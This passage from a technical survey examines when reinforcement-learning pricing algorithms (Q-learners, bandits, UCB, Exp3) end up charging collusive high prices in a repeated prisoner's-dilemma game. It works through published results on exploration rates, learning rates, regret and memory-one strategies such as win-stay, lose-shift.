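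Frequent exploration breaks the cycle by keeping the estimate for cooperating up to date. A seller who tried the high price in round 4 of the table would have lowered that estimate from 38.6 to about 37.3. With enough such trials, the estimate for cooperating falls along with the estimate for defecting, so the sellers have no reason to return to cooperating.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive the same threshold separately. They use a donation game, in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. They find that cooperation requires ε below 1 − √(c/b). Banchio and Mantegazza's game is a donation game with b = g and c = 2 − g, so the two formulas are identical.

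Banchio and Mantegazza also give a condition for any symmetric prisoner's dilemma, so it applies to the running example, which is not a donation game. With T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, the threshold for ε is about 0.17 when R is 32, 0.34 when R is 40 and 0.51 when R is 48. The usual ε of 0.1 is below all three thresholds, so memoryless sellers could cooperate at each of these values of R.

A rough balance shows how much time they would spend doing so. During a cooperative spell, a seller tries the low price in a fraction ε/2 of rounds and finds that it earns about T − R more than the estimate. During a spell of defection, the seller charges the low price almost every round and finds that it earns about R − P less. The estimate stays level overall if the ratio of defecting time to cooperating time is about

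(ε/2) × (T − R) / (R − P).

With the standard payoffs and ε = 0.1, this is 0.05 × 10 / 15, or one round of defection for every thirty of cooperation. The full equations give slightly more defection. Each seller prefers the low price about 4 per cent of the time and earns about 38.5 a round, compared with 40 under unbroken cooperation. At g = 1.8, the sellers prefer the low price less than 1 per cent of the time. These percentages measure how often an algorithm rates the low price higher. With ε = 0.1, an algorithm also departs from its preferred action in one round out of twenty.

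Starting values also matter. Banchio and Mantegazza start their algorithms with estimates higher than any payoff could justify, a common way of making a learner try everything early on. Each price in turn earns less than its estimate, and the two estimates fall together until they reach the cooperative level. Geng and colleagues also find that cooperation needs sufficiently optimistic starting values. In the smooth equations, pessimistic values lead to defection. In simulations of the random process at g = 1.8, every pair that started in the cooperative region cooperated, but so did some of the pairs that started outside it.

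Banchio and Mantegazza's proof makes the stronger assumption that both algorithms start with the same estimates. The estimates then stay identical forever in the smooth equations, but in a real run the first experiment separates them. Without this assumption the equations become chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start leads to entirely different paths. No proof covers where those paths end up, and the evidence comes from simulations. Coupling still appears when the starting values differ, though less often, and the pattern of cycles is similar. In one path that Banchio and Mantegazza plot, the estimates stay within half a per cent of each other more than 90 per cent of the time. The formula for the share of cooperation, derived for identical algorithms, also fits the simulations closely. Identical starts therefore probably do not cause the cooperation, but the exact threshold is proved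 only for algorithms that start with the same estimates.

Under the strategy definition of collusion, this behavior only looks like collusion. Geng and colleagues agree, arguing that defection remains the better action and that the learners miss this only because they explore too little and their estimates are biased. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that the result should still be called collusion because it is systematic. They would count as collusion any scheme, explicit or implicit, that gives sellers an incentive to keep prices above the competitive level. They also point out that the path of prices looks just like one from a model by Green and Porter (1984), in which firms that cannot observe each other's conduct hold prices high and fight short price wars when demand is unexpectedly low. In that model, the wars are a deliberate deterrent. Someone who saw only the prices could not tell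 the two cases apart, so occasional price wars are poor evidence that sellers are punishing each other.

### When exploration dies out

Banchio and Mantegazza's algorithms explore at a constant rate. *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2021) finds that, in the limit as exploration vanishes, what memoryless learners do depends on how they explore.

Without exploration, a pair of learners always settles into a stable state. Either both cooperate, each estimating the value of cooperating at R and the value of defecting at less than R, or both defect, each estimating the value of defecting at P and the value of cooperating at less than P. Rare experiments can move the pair from one stable state to another. As experiments become rarer, the pair spends nearly all its time in whichever state they are least likely to disrupt.

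For ε-greedy learners, the long-run outcome as experiments become rare is always mutual defection. One seller experimenting alone is enough to undermine cooperation, because undercutting raises its own profit and lowers its rival's. Entrenched defection is harder to leave. When both sellers estimate 25 for the low price and 12 for the high one, a seller that tries the high price alone earns 12 and learns nothing new. They earn 40 each only if both try the high price in the same round. At ε = 0.1, a given seller tries it in one round out of 20, and both do so together in one out of 400. At ε = 0.001, the figures are one in 2,000 and one in four million. As ε falls, joint experiments become rare much faster than single ones, whatever the payoffs.

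Logit learners, which Waltman and Kaymak call Boltzmann learners, can escape this. They explore less when an action looks worse. The probability of choosing the lower-rated action is

1 / (1 + e^(gap / temperature)),

where the gap is the difference between the two estimates and the temperature sets how freely the algorithm explores. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability shrinks roughly like e^(−gap / temperature), so an accident with a large gap becomes far rarer than one with a small gap.

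Take α = 1, at which each new payoff replaces the old estimate entirely. To leave entrenched defection, both sellers must choose the high price in the same round. Each faces a gap of P − S, and multiplying the two probabilities adds the gaps, which makes 2(P − S). After that one round, both estimate R for cooperating and stay there. To leave cooperation, one seller must defect across a gap of R − P. Cooperation is the more durable of the two if leaving it is the rarer accident:

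R − P > 2(P − S).

Adding P − S to both sides gives R − S > 3(P − S), or

(P − S) / (R − S) < 1/3.

The ratio is the distance from S to P as a fraction of the distance from S to R. In the running example it is 13/28, or 0.46, so the sellers end up defecting. For them to cooperate with P = 25 and S = 12, R would have to exceed 51, which is more than T, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. In Banchio and Mantegazza's game, the condition for cooperation holds when g is above 1.5.

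No other learning rate gives cooperation a better chance than α = 1. At a low α, one joint experiment raises the estimate for cooperating only part of the way from S to P, so the sellers need several to get it past P. Dolgopolov adds up how far each seller's estimate is below P before each of these experiments, and the sellers cooperate if the total for both is less than R − P. With S = 0, P = 1, R = 9 and α = 0.05, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.45, then to 0.88, and passes 1 on the third joint experiment. The total is about 3.3 and R − P is 8, so they cooperate. If P is 2 instead, they need five joint experiments. The total is then about 11.4 and R − P is only 7, so they defect. For any payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, a low enough α rules out cooperation.

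*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024), the version published in *Games and Economic Behavior*, again studies the limit as players stop experimenting and gives a closed formula in terms of the learning rate and the payoffs. When the learning rate α is 1, the formula agrees exactly with the results Waltman and Kaymak had proved by a different method, including that ε-greedy learners defect.

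Waltman and Kaymak's simulations provide a further check at lower learning rates. For each combination of payoffs and learning rate α, Waltman and Kaymak ran 50 pairs of learners, let exploration fade over 500,000 rounds, and counted the pairs in which both learners were cooperating at the end. In the table, the first number in each cell is for logit learners and the second is for ε-greedy learners.

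| S, P, R, T | (P − S) / (R − S) | α = 0.05 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9, 10 | 0.11 | 48 / 48 | 50 / 30 | 50 / 1 | 50 / 0 |
| 0, 2, 9, 10 | 0.22 | 1 / 13 | 50 / 2 | 49 / 0 | 49 / 0 |
| 0, 2, 6, 10 | 0.33 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 0, 3, 6, 10 | 0.50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Dolgopolov's formula fits the logit learners' results in every cell. It predicts cooperation in the seven cells where at least 48 pairs cooperated and defection in the seven where at most one did. In the remaining two, with 9 and 10 cooperating pairs, the two sides of the condition are equal. The ε-greedy learners match the theory only at high learning rates. At α = 0.05, up to 48 of the 50 pairs cooperated, although the limiting prediction is defection.

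In the textbook condition for cooperation, grim trigger can sustain the high price if δ is at least (T − R) / (T − P). This threshold depends on T but not S, while Dolgopolov's ratio depends on S but not T. In the running example, raising T from 50 to 60 would raise the textbook threshold from 0.4 to 0.57 and change nothing for the logit learners. Raising S from 12 to 20 would leave the threshold at 0.4 but lower the ratio from 0.46 to 0.25, low enough for logit learners with a high α to cooperate. Since S is what a seller still earns when its rival undercuts it, a market in which loyal customers protect that income would be more prone to this kind of cooperation, even if undercutting were just as tempting as elsewhere.

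According to Dolgopolov, the owner of such an algorithm can never do badly by choosing a learning rate of 1, because a lower rate can only make cooperation harder to reach. The owner should also try to have the algorithm explore about as often as its rival. The advice on learning rates depends heavily on the model. At α = 1 an algorithm judges each price by the last payoff it brought, which is sensible when payoffs never vary, but in a market with fluctuating demand it would judge a price by a single bad week. The advice also reverses for ε-greedy learners over a finite number of rounds. In the first row of the table, 48 of those pairs cooperated at α = 0.05 and none at α = 1.

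### Why the two results are compatible

For ε-greedy learners, the theorems seem to contradict each other. At g = 1.8, Banchio and Mantegazza find a cooperative end point for every ε below 0.67. In the same kind of model, Geng and colleagues calculate that the share of time in which cooperation is the preferred action approaches one as ε approaches zero. But Dolgopolov proves that the share of time spent cooperating falls to zero in the same limit.

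The theorems differ in which quantity is taken to a limit. Banchio and Mantegazza hold the experimentation rate ε fixed and make the updates tiny and frequent. Both sellers then experiment many times, and about equally often, before their estimates move noticeably, so luck averages out. Their estimates for the low price rise together, and they switch at nearly the same moment. Geng and colleagues make this approximation first and only then let ε go to zero. Dolgopolov holds the size of the updates fixed and makes experiments rare. The sellers then have time to settle after each experiment, and over a long enough wait one will, by chance, experiment far more than the other.

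Such a one-sided run can end the coupling. Suppose that α = 0.05 and δ = 0 in the running example, and that A's estimate for the low price has just passed 40 while B's is still 25. A starts undercutting. In the earlier example B soon followed, because its estimate for the low price was almost as high as its estimate for the high one. Now it is much lower, so B keeps charging the high price and earns 12 a round. After 15 rounds, B's estimate for the high price has fallen below 25 and B switches to the low price. A then faces a rival that always defects and learns to do the same, which leaves neither seller with a high estimate for cooperating that could bring it back to the high price.

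A smaller α makes a one-sided run less likely, because smaller updates require a longer run. The likelihood hardly depends on ε, which affects how long the sellers wait between experiments but not which seller experiments next. Escaping defection, however, depends heavily on ε. With α = 0.05, entrenched defectors in the running example need 13 joint experiments to raise their estimates for cooperating from 12 to above 25, and each lone experiment in between lowers an estimate again. There are about 38 lone experiments for every joint one at ε = 0.1, and about 4,000 at ε = 0.001. If ε shrinks while α stays fixed, the pair eventually falls into defection and practically never gets out. Falling into defection becomes so rare when α shrinks and ε stays fixed that the cooperative cycle can go on indefinitely.

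Waltman and Kaymak's simulations happen to test the same game that Banchio and Mantegazza use. Subtracting 1.8 from each of Banchio and Mantegazza's payoffs at g = 1.8 and multiplying by 5 gives 0, 1, 9 and 10, the first row of the table. After 500,000 rounds, when ε had fallen below 0.01, nearly all the ε-greedy pairs with small updates (α = 0.05) were cooperating, but none of those with the largest possible updates were.

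A real seller's algorithm takes steps of a definite size and makes a finite number of pricing decisions, so neither limit describes it. A program that reprices every hour would take more than eleven years to complete the 100,000 rounds of Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, and 57 years to complete the 500,000 of Waltman and Kaymak's. Repricing every minute would shorten these periods to ten weeks and about a year. Over such periods, whether cooperation starts matters more than whether it would eventually break down. Whether it starts depends on the starting estimates and the early exploration, both of which the seller's programmers choose.

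## Does the way an algorithm explores decide whether it cooperates?

For bandit algorithms that learn only from the prices they charge, the outcome depends largely on how they explore, because this determines how often two sellers try the same price in the same round. Sellers that explore at random and independently of each other tend to end up competing, while two copies of an algorithm that makes no random choices end up cooperating.

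Douglas and colleagues prove both results for their bandits, which have no information that a rival exists and rate each price by its average payoff over all past rounds. The bandits count as colluding if, from some round on, both always rate the high price above the low one. Douglas and colleagues call this naive collusion, which is a form of seeming collusion.

### When the high price looks better

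Take all the rounds in which a seller charged the high price, and let h be the share of them in which its rival did so too. Let l be the share of the seller's low-price rounds in which the rival also charged the low price. Douglas and colleagues call these shares synchronicity. The high price has the better average if

hR + (1 − h)S > lP + (1 − l)T,

which rearranges to

(R − S)h + (T − P)l > T − S.

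In the running example this is 28h + 25l > 38.

Suppose the rival charges the high price in a share q of rounds, whatever the seller does. Then h is q, l is 1 − q, and the left-hand side is 25 + 3q, which cannot exceed 28. Independent sellers therefore always find the low price better. In any prisoner's dilemma, the high price can look better only if h and l add up to more than 1, which means that the rival charges the high price more often when the seller charges it than when the seller charges the low price.

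Douglas and colleagues give two histories of twelve rounds that lead to opposite verdicts even though the two sellers match in ten rounds of each, so counting matches is not enough. The table shows the calculations for both, using the payoffs of the running example. History B has the same counts as the earlier example of a bandit that came to prefer the high price.

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
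| Rounds with both at the high price | 10 | 5 |
| Rounds with only seller 1 at the high price | 1 | 1 |
| Rounds with only seller 2 at the high price | 1 | 1 |
| Rounds with both at the low price | 0 | 5 |
| h | 10/11 | 5/6 |
| l | 0 | 5/6 |
| 28h + 25l | 25.5 | 44.2 |
| Average payoff from the high price | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Average payoff from the low price | 50 | 29.2 |

In history A, the sellers have cooperated almost throughout. Each has charged the low price once, while its rival charged the high price, and both now prefer to undercut. In history B, five joint rounds at the low price have reduced that price's average payoff, so both prefer the high price. A period of competition can therefore make later cooperation more likely.

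### Random exploration that never stops

Under constant ε-greedy exploration, a seller's experiments are unrelated to what its rival is doing at the time. If ε is 0.1 and both sellers currently prefer the high price, the rival charges it in 95 per cent of rounds, whether the seller is following its preference or experimenting. The high price then earns the seller 38.6 on average and the low price 48.75. If the rival prefers the low price instead, the averages are 13.4 and 26.25, so the low price earns more in both cases. Douglas and colleagues prove that two agents that explore this way never learn to collude in the long run, whatever the payoffs and however small ε is.

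This seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose memoryless Q-learners cooperated most of the time while exploring at a constant rate. The results probably differ because the two kinds of learner weight old payoffs differently. Coupling requires a seller that has been undercut to follow its rival down quickly. If a Q-learner with α = 0.05 values the high price at 38, a single undercut lowers that estimate to 36.7. A bandit that has charged the high price 1,000 times, also for an average of 38, must be undercut 40 times in a row before its average falls to 37. Meanwhile, the rival earns 50 a round and learns that undercutting is profitable, so the two no longer change prices together.

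Douglas and colleagues extend their proof to algorithms that keep a minimum probability of trying each price, as long as both sellers' probabilities eventually settle. To show why the probabilities must settle, they describe two sellers who charge the high price with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd rounds. Each picks at random, but both are more likely to charge the low price in odd rounds. With R at 48, the high price earns about 42 on average and the low price about 38, so both sellers rate the high price higher. Two shops that both try discounts mainly at weekends would be in a similar position.

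Sellers can also end up charging high prices when their experiments start out independent. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), sellers experiment independently, fit demand models that ignore rivals' prices, and then use those models to set their own prices. Their prices then begin to move together. Each seller underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price, because its rival has usually raised its price at the same time.

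### Exploration that fades

A seller whose payoffs never changed would lose money by exploring forever, because it would keep trying a price it already knew to be worse. Many algorithms therefore explore less over time, which makes the outcome depend partly on chance.

The simplest of these is explore-then-commit, which works like an A/B test. The seller picks prices at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the one with the higher average payoff. If they explore for only one round, two such sellers collude with probability 25 per cent, whatever the payoffs. Each assigns the price it hasn't tried the worst possible payoff and commits to the one it has, so they collude only if both picked the high price.

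Longer trials make this much less likely. After ten rounds in the running example, the probability is about 7 per cent, which is the combined chance of all the histories in which both sellers find the high price better. The sellers need to match in at least seven of the ten rounds, when chance alone would give them five. Douglas and colleagues prove that the probability declines exponentially with the length of the trial. In their approximation, it shrinks like e^(−Ct) after t rounds, where

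C = (T − R + P − S)² / (2[(R − S)² + (T − P)²] + (R − S + T − P)²).

For the running example, C is 529/5,627, or 0.094, so each additional round reduces the probability by about 9 per cent. After 100 rounds almost no pair would collude.

Exploration that fades gradually works differently. Douglas and colleagues start with ε at 1 and multiply it by a constant slightly below 1 after every round. Early on, both sellers choose almost at random and learn to prefer the low price. As they settle there, they mostly earn P from it, and its average sinks towards P. The average for the high price depends on the seller's occasional experiments. The rival matches only about a quarter of them, because it is already charging the low price in most of the later ones. The high price therefore averages about S + (R − S)/4, and it looks better if

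(P − S) / (R − S) < 1/4.

Simulations of 10,000 rounds roughly agree with this boundary. In the running example, the high price would average 19, which is less than 25, so the sellers should compete. If P were 15, they would probably collude. The same ratio determined what Dolgopolov's logit learners did at a learning rate of 1, but the threshold was one third.

More exploration reliably prevents collusion under explore-then-commit, but not here. When exploration fades more slowly, the share of matched experiments moves closer to a quarter. This makes the outcome easier to predict, and when the ratio is below the threshold, that outcome is collusion.

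*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) models players who are less likely to explore when they expect higher payoffs, so they rarely leave an outcome that is profitable for everyone. The paper applies this to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and can respond to past play. Under its conditions, the firms inevitably collude in the long run.

### Algorithms that make no random choices

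Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms explore without randomness. At each step, the algorithm adds a bonus to each price's average payoff and charges the price with the highest total. The bonus is larger for prices it has tried less often, so it can return to a price with a low average payoff if it has tried that price only a few times.

Two sellers using the same deterministic algorithm always set the same price, because they both start with an empty record and then earn the same payoff in each round. The high price therefore always earns each seller 40 and the low price 25, so once they have tried both, they permanently prefer the high price. Douglas and colleagues prove this for every deterministic bandit algorithm that tries each price at least once and ignores the order of past payoffs.

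UCB needs a rule for ties, because in the first round it has tried neither price. If the sellers break the tie at random, one may charge the high price and the other the low one. In round 2, each must try the price it has not yet charged, so they swap. Both have then earned 12 from the high price and 50 from the low one, so their records are identical again. They charge the low price together and earn 25 each round, until the bonus makes them both try the high price again and earn 40. The high price's average rises to 26, and the low price's average falls below that after 25 joint rounds at the low price. Collusion still follows as long as the bonus is large enough, and in the running example almost any setting is.

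In *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms* (2021), Hansen, Misra and Pai had already proved a similar result for two UCB sellers with two prices and payoffs that never vary. From the third round on, the sellers always charge the same price, and the share of rounds at the low price approaches zero. If the running example's payoffs are rescaled to the range 0 to 1, their formula implies fewer than 200 low-price rounds in the first million.

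Random variation in payoffs can break this pattern. Hansen and his co-authors simulated two UCB sellers with 91 possible prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a joint monopoly price of 0.80. Each seller saw its profit plus random noise. After two million rounds, the median price was 0.47 with the heaviest noise and 0.75 with the lightest. The sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3 per cent of simulations with the heaviest noise and 69 per cent with the lightest. Noise gives the sellers different records, so they try prices at different times and learn that undercutting is profitable. With ε-greedy sellers, the median price stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

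Hansen and his co-authors also let the shocks grow or shrink over time, and concluded that early noise is especially important for separating the two sellers. A market where demand is steady when sellers install their software may therefore be at greater risk than one where demand becomes steady later.

Differences between the sellers also make collusion less certain. Douglas and colleagues ran 73,000 simulations with random payoffs in which two UCB sellers gave different weight to the bonus, and 41.3 per cent ended in collusion. In another 71,000, one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other, and 37.7 per cent ended in collusion. Long head starts prevented collusion only slightly more often than short ones. Small changes in the payoffs or settings could reverse the outcome, with no clear pattern.

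The risk of high prices seems lower when sellers use entirely different algorithms. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested four bandit algorithms against themselves and each other in several pricing games with 21 prices. Only UCB playing against itself produced prices clearly above the competitive level, and even then results varied widely between runs. This suggests that two firms are more likely to end up with high prices if they buy the same software from one supplier than if each chooses its own.

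### Why low regret rules out lasting cooperation

Some algorithms are guaranteed to have low regret against every possible rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, this guarantee rules out lasting cooperation, and the proof is short.

Compare what a seller earned with what it would have earned by always charging the low price, holding the rival's prices fixed. The rounds in which it charged the low price anyway make no difference. If both charged the high price, the seller earned 40 instead of 50 and lost 10. If it charged the high price alone, it earned 12 instead of 25 and lost 13. Each cooperative move therefore costs at least 10. If the seller made k such moves in N rounds,

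regret ≥ 10k, so k/N ≤ (regret/N) / 10.

The share of cooperative moves is at most the average regret divided by 10. For other payoffs, the divisor is the smaller of T − R and P − S.

Suppose an algorithm's regret after N rounds can never exceed 50√N. After 10,000 rounds its average regret is at most 0.5, so it has cooperated in at most 5 per cent of rounds. After a million rounds, the limit is 0.5 per cent. These limits hold whatever the rival does, even if the rival is a copy of the algorithm.

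Exp3 is a bandit algorithm with a guarantee of this kind, as Bichler and colleagues note in their survey. It picks prices at random, favouring those that have done well, and divides each payoff by the probability of picking that price. If it tries the low price with probability 0.1 and earns 50, it records 500 to make up for the rounds in which it didn't try that price. Its total for each price therefore estimates what that price would have earned over all rounds, including those in which Exp3 charged the other price.

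Measured this way, the low price is always at least 10 a round better. Bichler and colleagues prove more generally that if an algorithm almost never chooses a price with a clearly worse record of this kind, it stops playing actions that other actions always beat. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only the low price. But exploration fades so slowly in the versions of Exp3 that provably have this property that the researchers consider them impractical. The faster version they tested, which the theorem does not cover, also reached competitive prices.

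UCB has only the standard guarantee of low regret, which assumes each price has a fixed distribution of payoffs, so it does not cover a rival that is also learning. When two UCB sellers both charge the high price, each earns 10 less per round than it would by undercutting. But in their own records, the low price has earned about 25 whenever they tried it, so the high price appears to earn 15 more.

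Cooperation therefore depends on whether an algorithm compares the two prices against the same behaviour by the rival, not only on how random the algorithm is. With steady payoffs, Exp3's exploration can also fade, but its guarantee rules out the collusion that other rules with fading exploration allow.

A guarantee of low regret rules out genuine collusion as well as apparent collusion. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) points out that when two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the running example it grows by 10 a round. Yet a seller that switched to always undercutting a tit-for-tat rival would earn 50 once and then 25 a round, compared with the 40 a round it was earning. Ordinary regret does not count this later loss because it treats the rival's past moves as fixed.

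*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) studies policy regret, which, unlike standard regret, accounts for the rival's reactions. It shows that in some settings an algorithm cannot do well on both measures. A seller may therefore have good reason to accept high standard regret, so high standard regret alone does not show that an algorithm has learned badly.

The proof relies on the low price being better by a fixed amount whatever the rival does. In other pricing games, low regret may allow more outcomes. Bichler and colleagues calculated outcomes for a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers, and found that some outcomes with no regret still included prices that are always worse than another price.

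### Learning from prices the seller did not charge

A seller that can work out what its other prices would have earned does not need to explore at all. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compare algorithms that learn only from the price they charged with algorithms that update their estimates for every price after each round. They call the former asynchronous and the latter synchronous. (Their terms have nothing to do with the synchronicity of Douglas and colleagues.)

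The method has a simple effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Take the earlier pair of memoryless sellers, who stay at the high price because they value it at 40 and the low price at 25 and have stopped exploring. Now suppose that each also updates its estimate for the low price, using the 50 it would have earned by undercutting. With α = 0.1, after n rounds the low price's estimate exceeds the high price's by

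10 − 25 × 0.9ⁿ.

This is −15 at the start and turns positive after nine rounds. Both sellers then switch to the low price. They never switch back, because the low price would have earned at least 10 more in every later round too.

Asker and his co-authors tested this with two sellers of identical goods. Each unit cost the sellers 2, and customers would pay up to 10. The algorithms had no memory of past prices, gave no weight to future profits and never tried prices at random. They started with estimates higher than any possible profit, which led them to try many prices. In 100 runs, the sellers that learned only from the price they charged ended with a median price of 8.34, and none ended below 5.06. When sellers learned about every price, all 100 runs settled at 2.13, one of the two equilibrium prices, after about 105 rounds.

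They also prove that if such sellers learn about every price and settle on fixed prices, those prices must be an equilibrium of the single-round game. Sellers that learn only about the price they charge can get stuck at any available price if their starting estimates vary enough.

Adding random experiments for a limited period lowered prices only modestly. It also slowed learning and made the sellers charge prices they estimated to be worse. This seems to conflict with the long-run results for ε-greedy bandits, but those agents never stop experimenting, while Asker and his co-authors switched the experiments off before measuring where prices settled.

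To calculate what every price would have earned, a seller needs to know its rival's price and how customers respond to prices. Some have proposed banning the use of rivals' prices as a remedy for collusion, but this could take away information that makes memoryless algorithms compete. In another version, however, the sellers knew only that customers buy less at higher prices, and used this to correct estimates that contradicted their own sales. Prices still fell far more than they did with random experiments.

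Better information does not guarantee competitive prices when algorithms take future profits into account. Asker and colleagues gave their sellers a memory of the last round's prices and a positive discount factor, and even sellers that learned about every price ended up charging more than the competitive level. Their prices were still well below those of sellers that learned only from the price they charged.

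## Can algorithms that remember the last round learn to reward and punish?

Two Q-learners that remember the last round can learn to punish an undercut and then return to the high price. The strategy they learn is often win-stay, lose-shift. A pair can provably learn it even if both sellers always defected at the start, but the proof relies on the two sharing one set of estimates, which competing firms would not do.

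Without memory, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that algorithms that respond to past play have far more equilibria, including cooperative ones.

### Early experiments

In early experiments with Q-learners, such as those of Sandholm and Crites (1996), cooperation hardly exceeded 30 per cent, according to *Q-Learning to Cooperate* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2018). That preliminary report, which came before the same economists' better-known pricing experiments, found much more cooperation.

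Calvano and colleagues tried several hundred combinations of settings and ran 1,000 pairs of algorithms on each. The algorithms began by choosing entirely at random and explored less over time. A run ended once neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 25,000 rounds, which took 150,000 to 200,000 rounds on average. With many combinations, both algorithms cooperated in more than 90 per cent of the last 25,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers had allowed too few rounds and too little exploration.

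The pairs almost never learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that if one of two grim-trigger players experiments with defection even once, both can end up defecting for a very long time. This lowers their payoffs, so the algorithms learn to avoid the strategy.

Cooperation depended on the discount factor δ, but differently from what the textbook condition suggests. In one game, grim trigger is an equilibrium from δ = 1/3 and win-stay, lose-shift from δ = 1/2, yet cooperation appeared only at about δ = 2/3. It rose until δ reached about 0.95, then fell. At intermediate values of δ, most cooperating pairs used win-stay, lose-shift. At higher values, pairs cooperated through strategies that led back to mutual cooperation but were only approximate best responses to each other, or not best responses at all. Some of that cooperation was therefore only seeming collusion under the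 strategy definition.

The payoff S also had a large effect on cooperation, although it appears in neither threshold. Calvano and colleagues had no convincing explanation for the pattern.

### Strategies that reproduce themselves

A strategy can last between two Q-learners only if a seller that learns against a rival using it ends up using it too. Usui and Ueda found that only always defect, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift meet this condition.

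The table shows what a seller in the running example earns from each price against a rival that plays win-stay, lose-shift, with δ = 0.9. After the current round, the seller follows the same strategy.

| Last round | High price now | Low price now |
|---|---|---|
| Both charged the same price | 40 for ever, worth 400 | 50, then 25, then 40 for ever, worth 396.5 |
| They charged different prices | 12, then 25, then 40 for ever, worth 358.5 | 25, then 40 for ever, worth 385 |

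The better price in each row is the one that win-stay, lose-shift prescribes, so the strategy reproduces itself. In the second row this is true at any discount factor, since the low price earns more immediately and also ends the punishment a round sooner. In the first row, the two options differ only in the first two rounds, so the high price is better if

R + δR > T + δP.

Rearranging this gives the threshold for δ stated earlier, (T − R) / (R − P), which is 0.67 in the running example. When R is 32, the threshold is above 1, so no δ can meet it. When R is 48, it is only 2/23, or 0.09, so even very impatient sellers could use the strategy. One round of punishment can deter undercutting only if 2R exceeds T + P, which requires R to be above 37.5 when T = 50 and P = 25.

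Even when win-stay, lose-shift deters undercutting, it does so by a small margin. At δ = 0.9, undercutting a rival that uses it lowers a seller's payoff by 3.5 out of 400, compared with 125 against a grim-trigger rival. A learner therefore needs much more accurate estimates to recognize that undercutting the more forgiving rival is a mistake.

Tit-for-tat fails for a more general reason than the endless alternation described earlier. A tit-for-tat rival responds only to the seller's last price, so the seller faces the same prospects whether both cooperated in the last round or only the seller did. The same price must then be best in both cases, but tit-for-tat requires the high price in the first and the low price in the second. A seller learning against a tit-for-tat rival therefore cannot learn tit-for-tat itself unless the two prices happen to be worth exactly the same.

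Usui and Ueda also calculated what the seller would learn instead. In the running example, it would learn to always cooperate if δ is above 0.46, to always defect if δ is below 0.4, and to repeat its own last action if δ is in between. If one seller learns to always cooperate, the other does best by always defecting, so a pair that started with tit-for-tat would not keep it.

One result in Usui and Ueda's simulations contradicts the theory. Against a fixed grim-trigger rival, a Q-learner with δ = 0.2 should have learned to always defect, because the threshold in that game was 0.4. It learned grim trigger instead, even though the threat of punishment was too weak to make undercutting unprofitable. Once the learner had undercut, the rival never cooperated again, so the learner updated its estimate for undercutting a cooperative rival only once, and the estimate stayed far too low. When the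 rival made a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, mutual cooperation could recur, and the learner came to always defect, as the theory predicts.

Usui and Ueda considered only pairs in which both players use the same strategy. Meylahn and Janssen's *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One* (2022) used computer algebra to find every equilibrium pair in three games, including pairs with different strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium pairs are the same three strategies, each played against itself. The other games were the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, and hawk-dove, where each player wants to give way if the other is aggressive. Win-stay, lose-shift played against itself was the only pair that could be an equilibrium in all three games.

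### How exploration weakens the punishment

These thresholds assume that the rival never departs from its strategy. Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, worked out what happens when both players explore at a constant rate. Their learning rule is a close relative of Q-learning that values the next round at the average over its own possible choices, experiments included, instead of at the best one. With general payoffs, their condition for win-stay, lose-shift becomes

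δ > [(1 − ε/2)(T − R) + (ε/2)(P − S)] / [(1 − ε)²(R − P)].

Without exploration, the threshold is the same as before. At ε = 0.1, the threshold in the running example rises from 0.67 to 0.84, and once ε exceeds about 0.17, no discount factor is high enough. Most of the increase comes from the denominator. A rival that sometimes acts at random is less reliable both at punishing and at returning to the high price, so the seller has less to lose by undercutting.

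The condition also contains S, because a seller that charges the high price must now allow for a rival that may experiment with the low one. This may partly explain why S affected cooperation in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, whose algorithms explored heavily while learning.

Exploration affects grim trigger differently, because it can give a seller stuck at the low price a reason to raise it. Suppose two sellers at the low price are very patient and experiments are rare. A seller that raises its price usually loses P − S. But with probability ε/2 the rival experiments with the high price in the same round, and both then cooperate for about 1/ε rounds, until the next experiment. Each seller gains R − P per round of cooperation, so the expected gain from raising the price is about half of R − P. If P − S is smaller than that, the seller does better by continually trying the high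 price, and grim trigger no longer reproduces itself. In the running example, P − S is 13 and half of R − P is 7.5, so grim trigger remains stable, although its cooperation still ends at the first experiment.

The learning rate α affects how quickly sellers using win-stay, lose-shift return to cooperation after one of them experiments with a low price. Suppose both sellers have learned the values in the table, and one tries the low price after a round of mutual cooperation. The other earns 12 and moves to a situation worth 385, so its estimate for the high price drops from 400 towards 358.5. With α = 0.15, the estimate drops to 393.8, below the 396.5 for the low price, so this seller starts to undercut too. This in turn disrupts the first seller's play, and the two do not return to unbroken cooperation until the tenth round. With α = 0.05, the estimate drops only to 397.9, and both are back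 at the high price in the third round.

### A proof that starts from always defect

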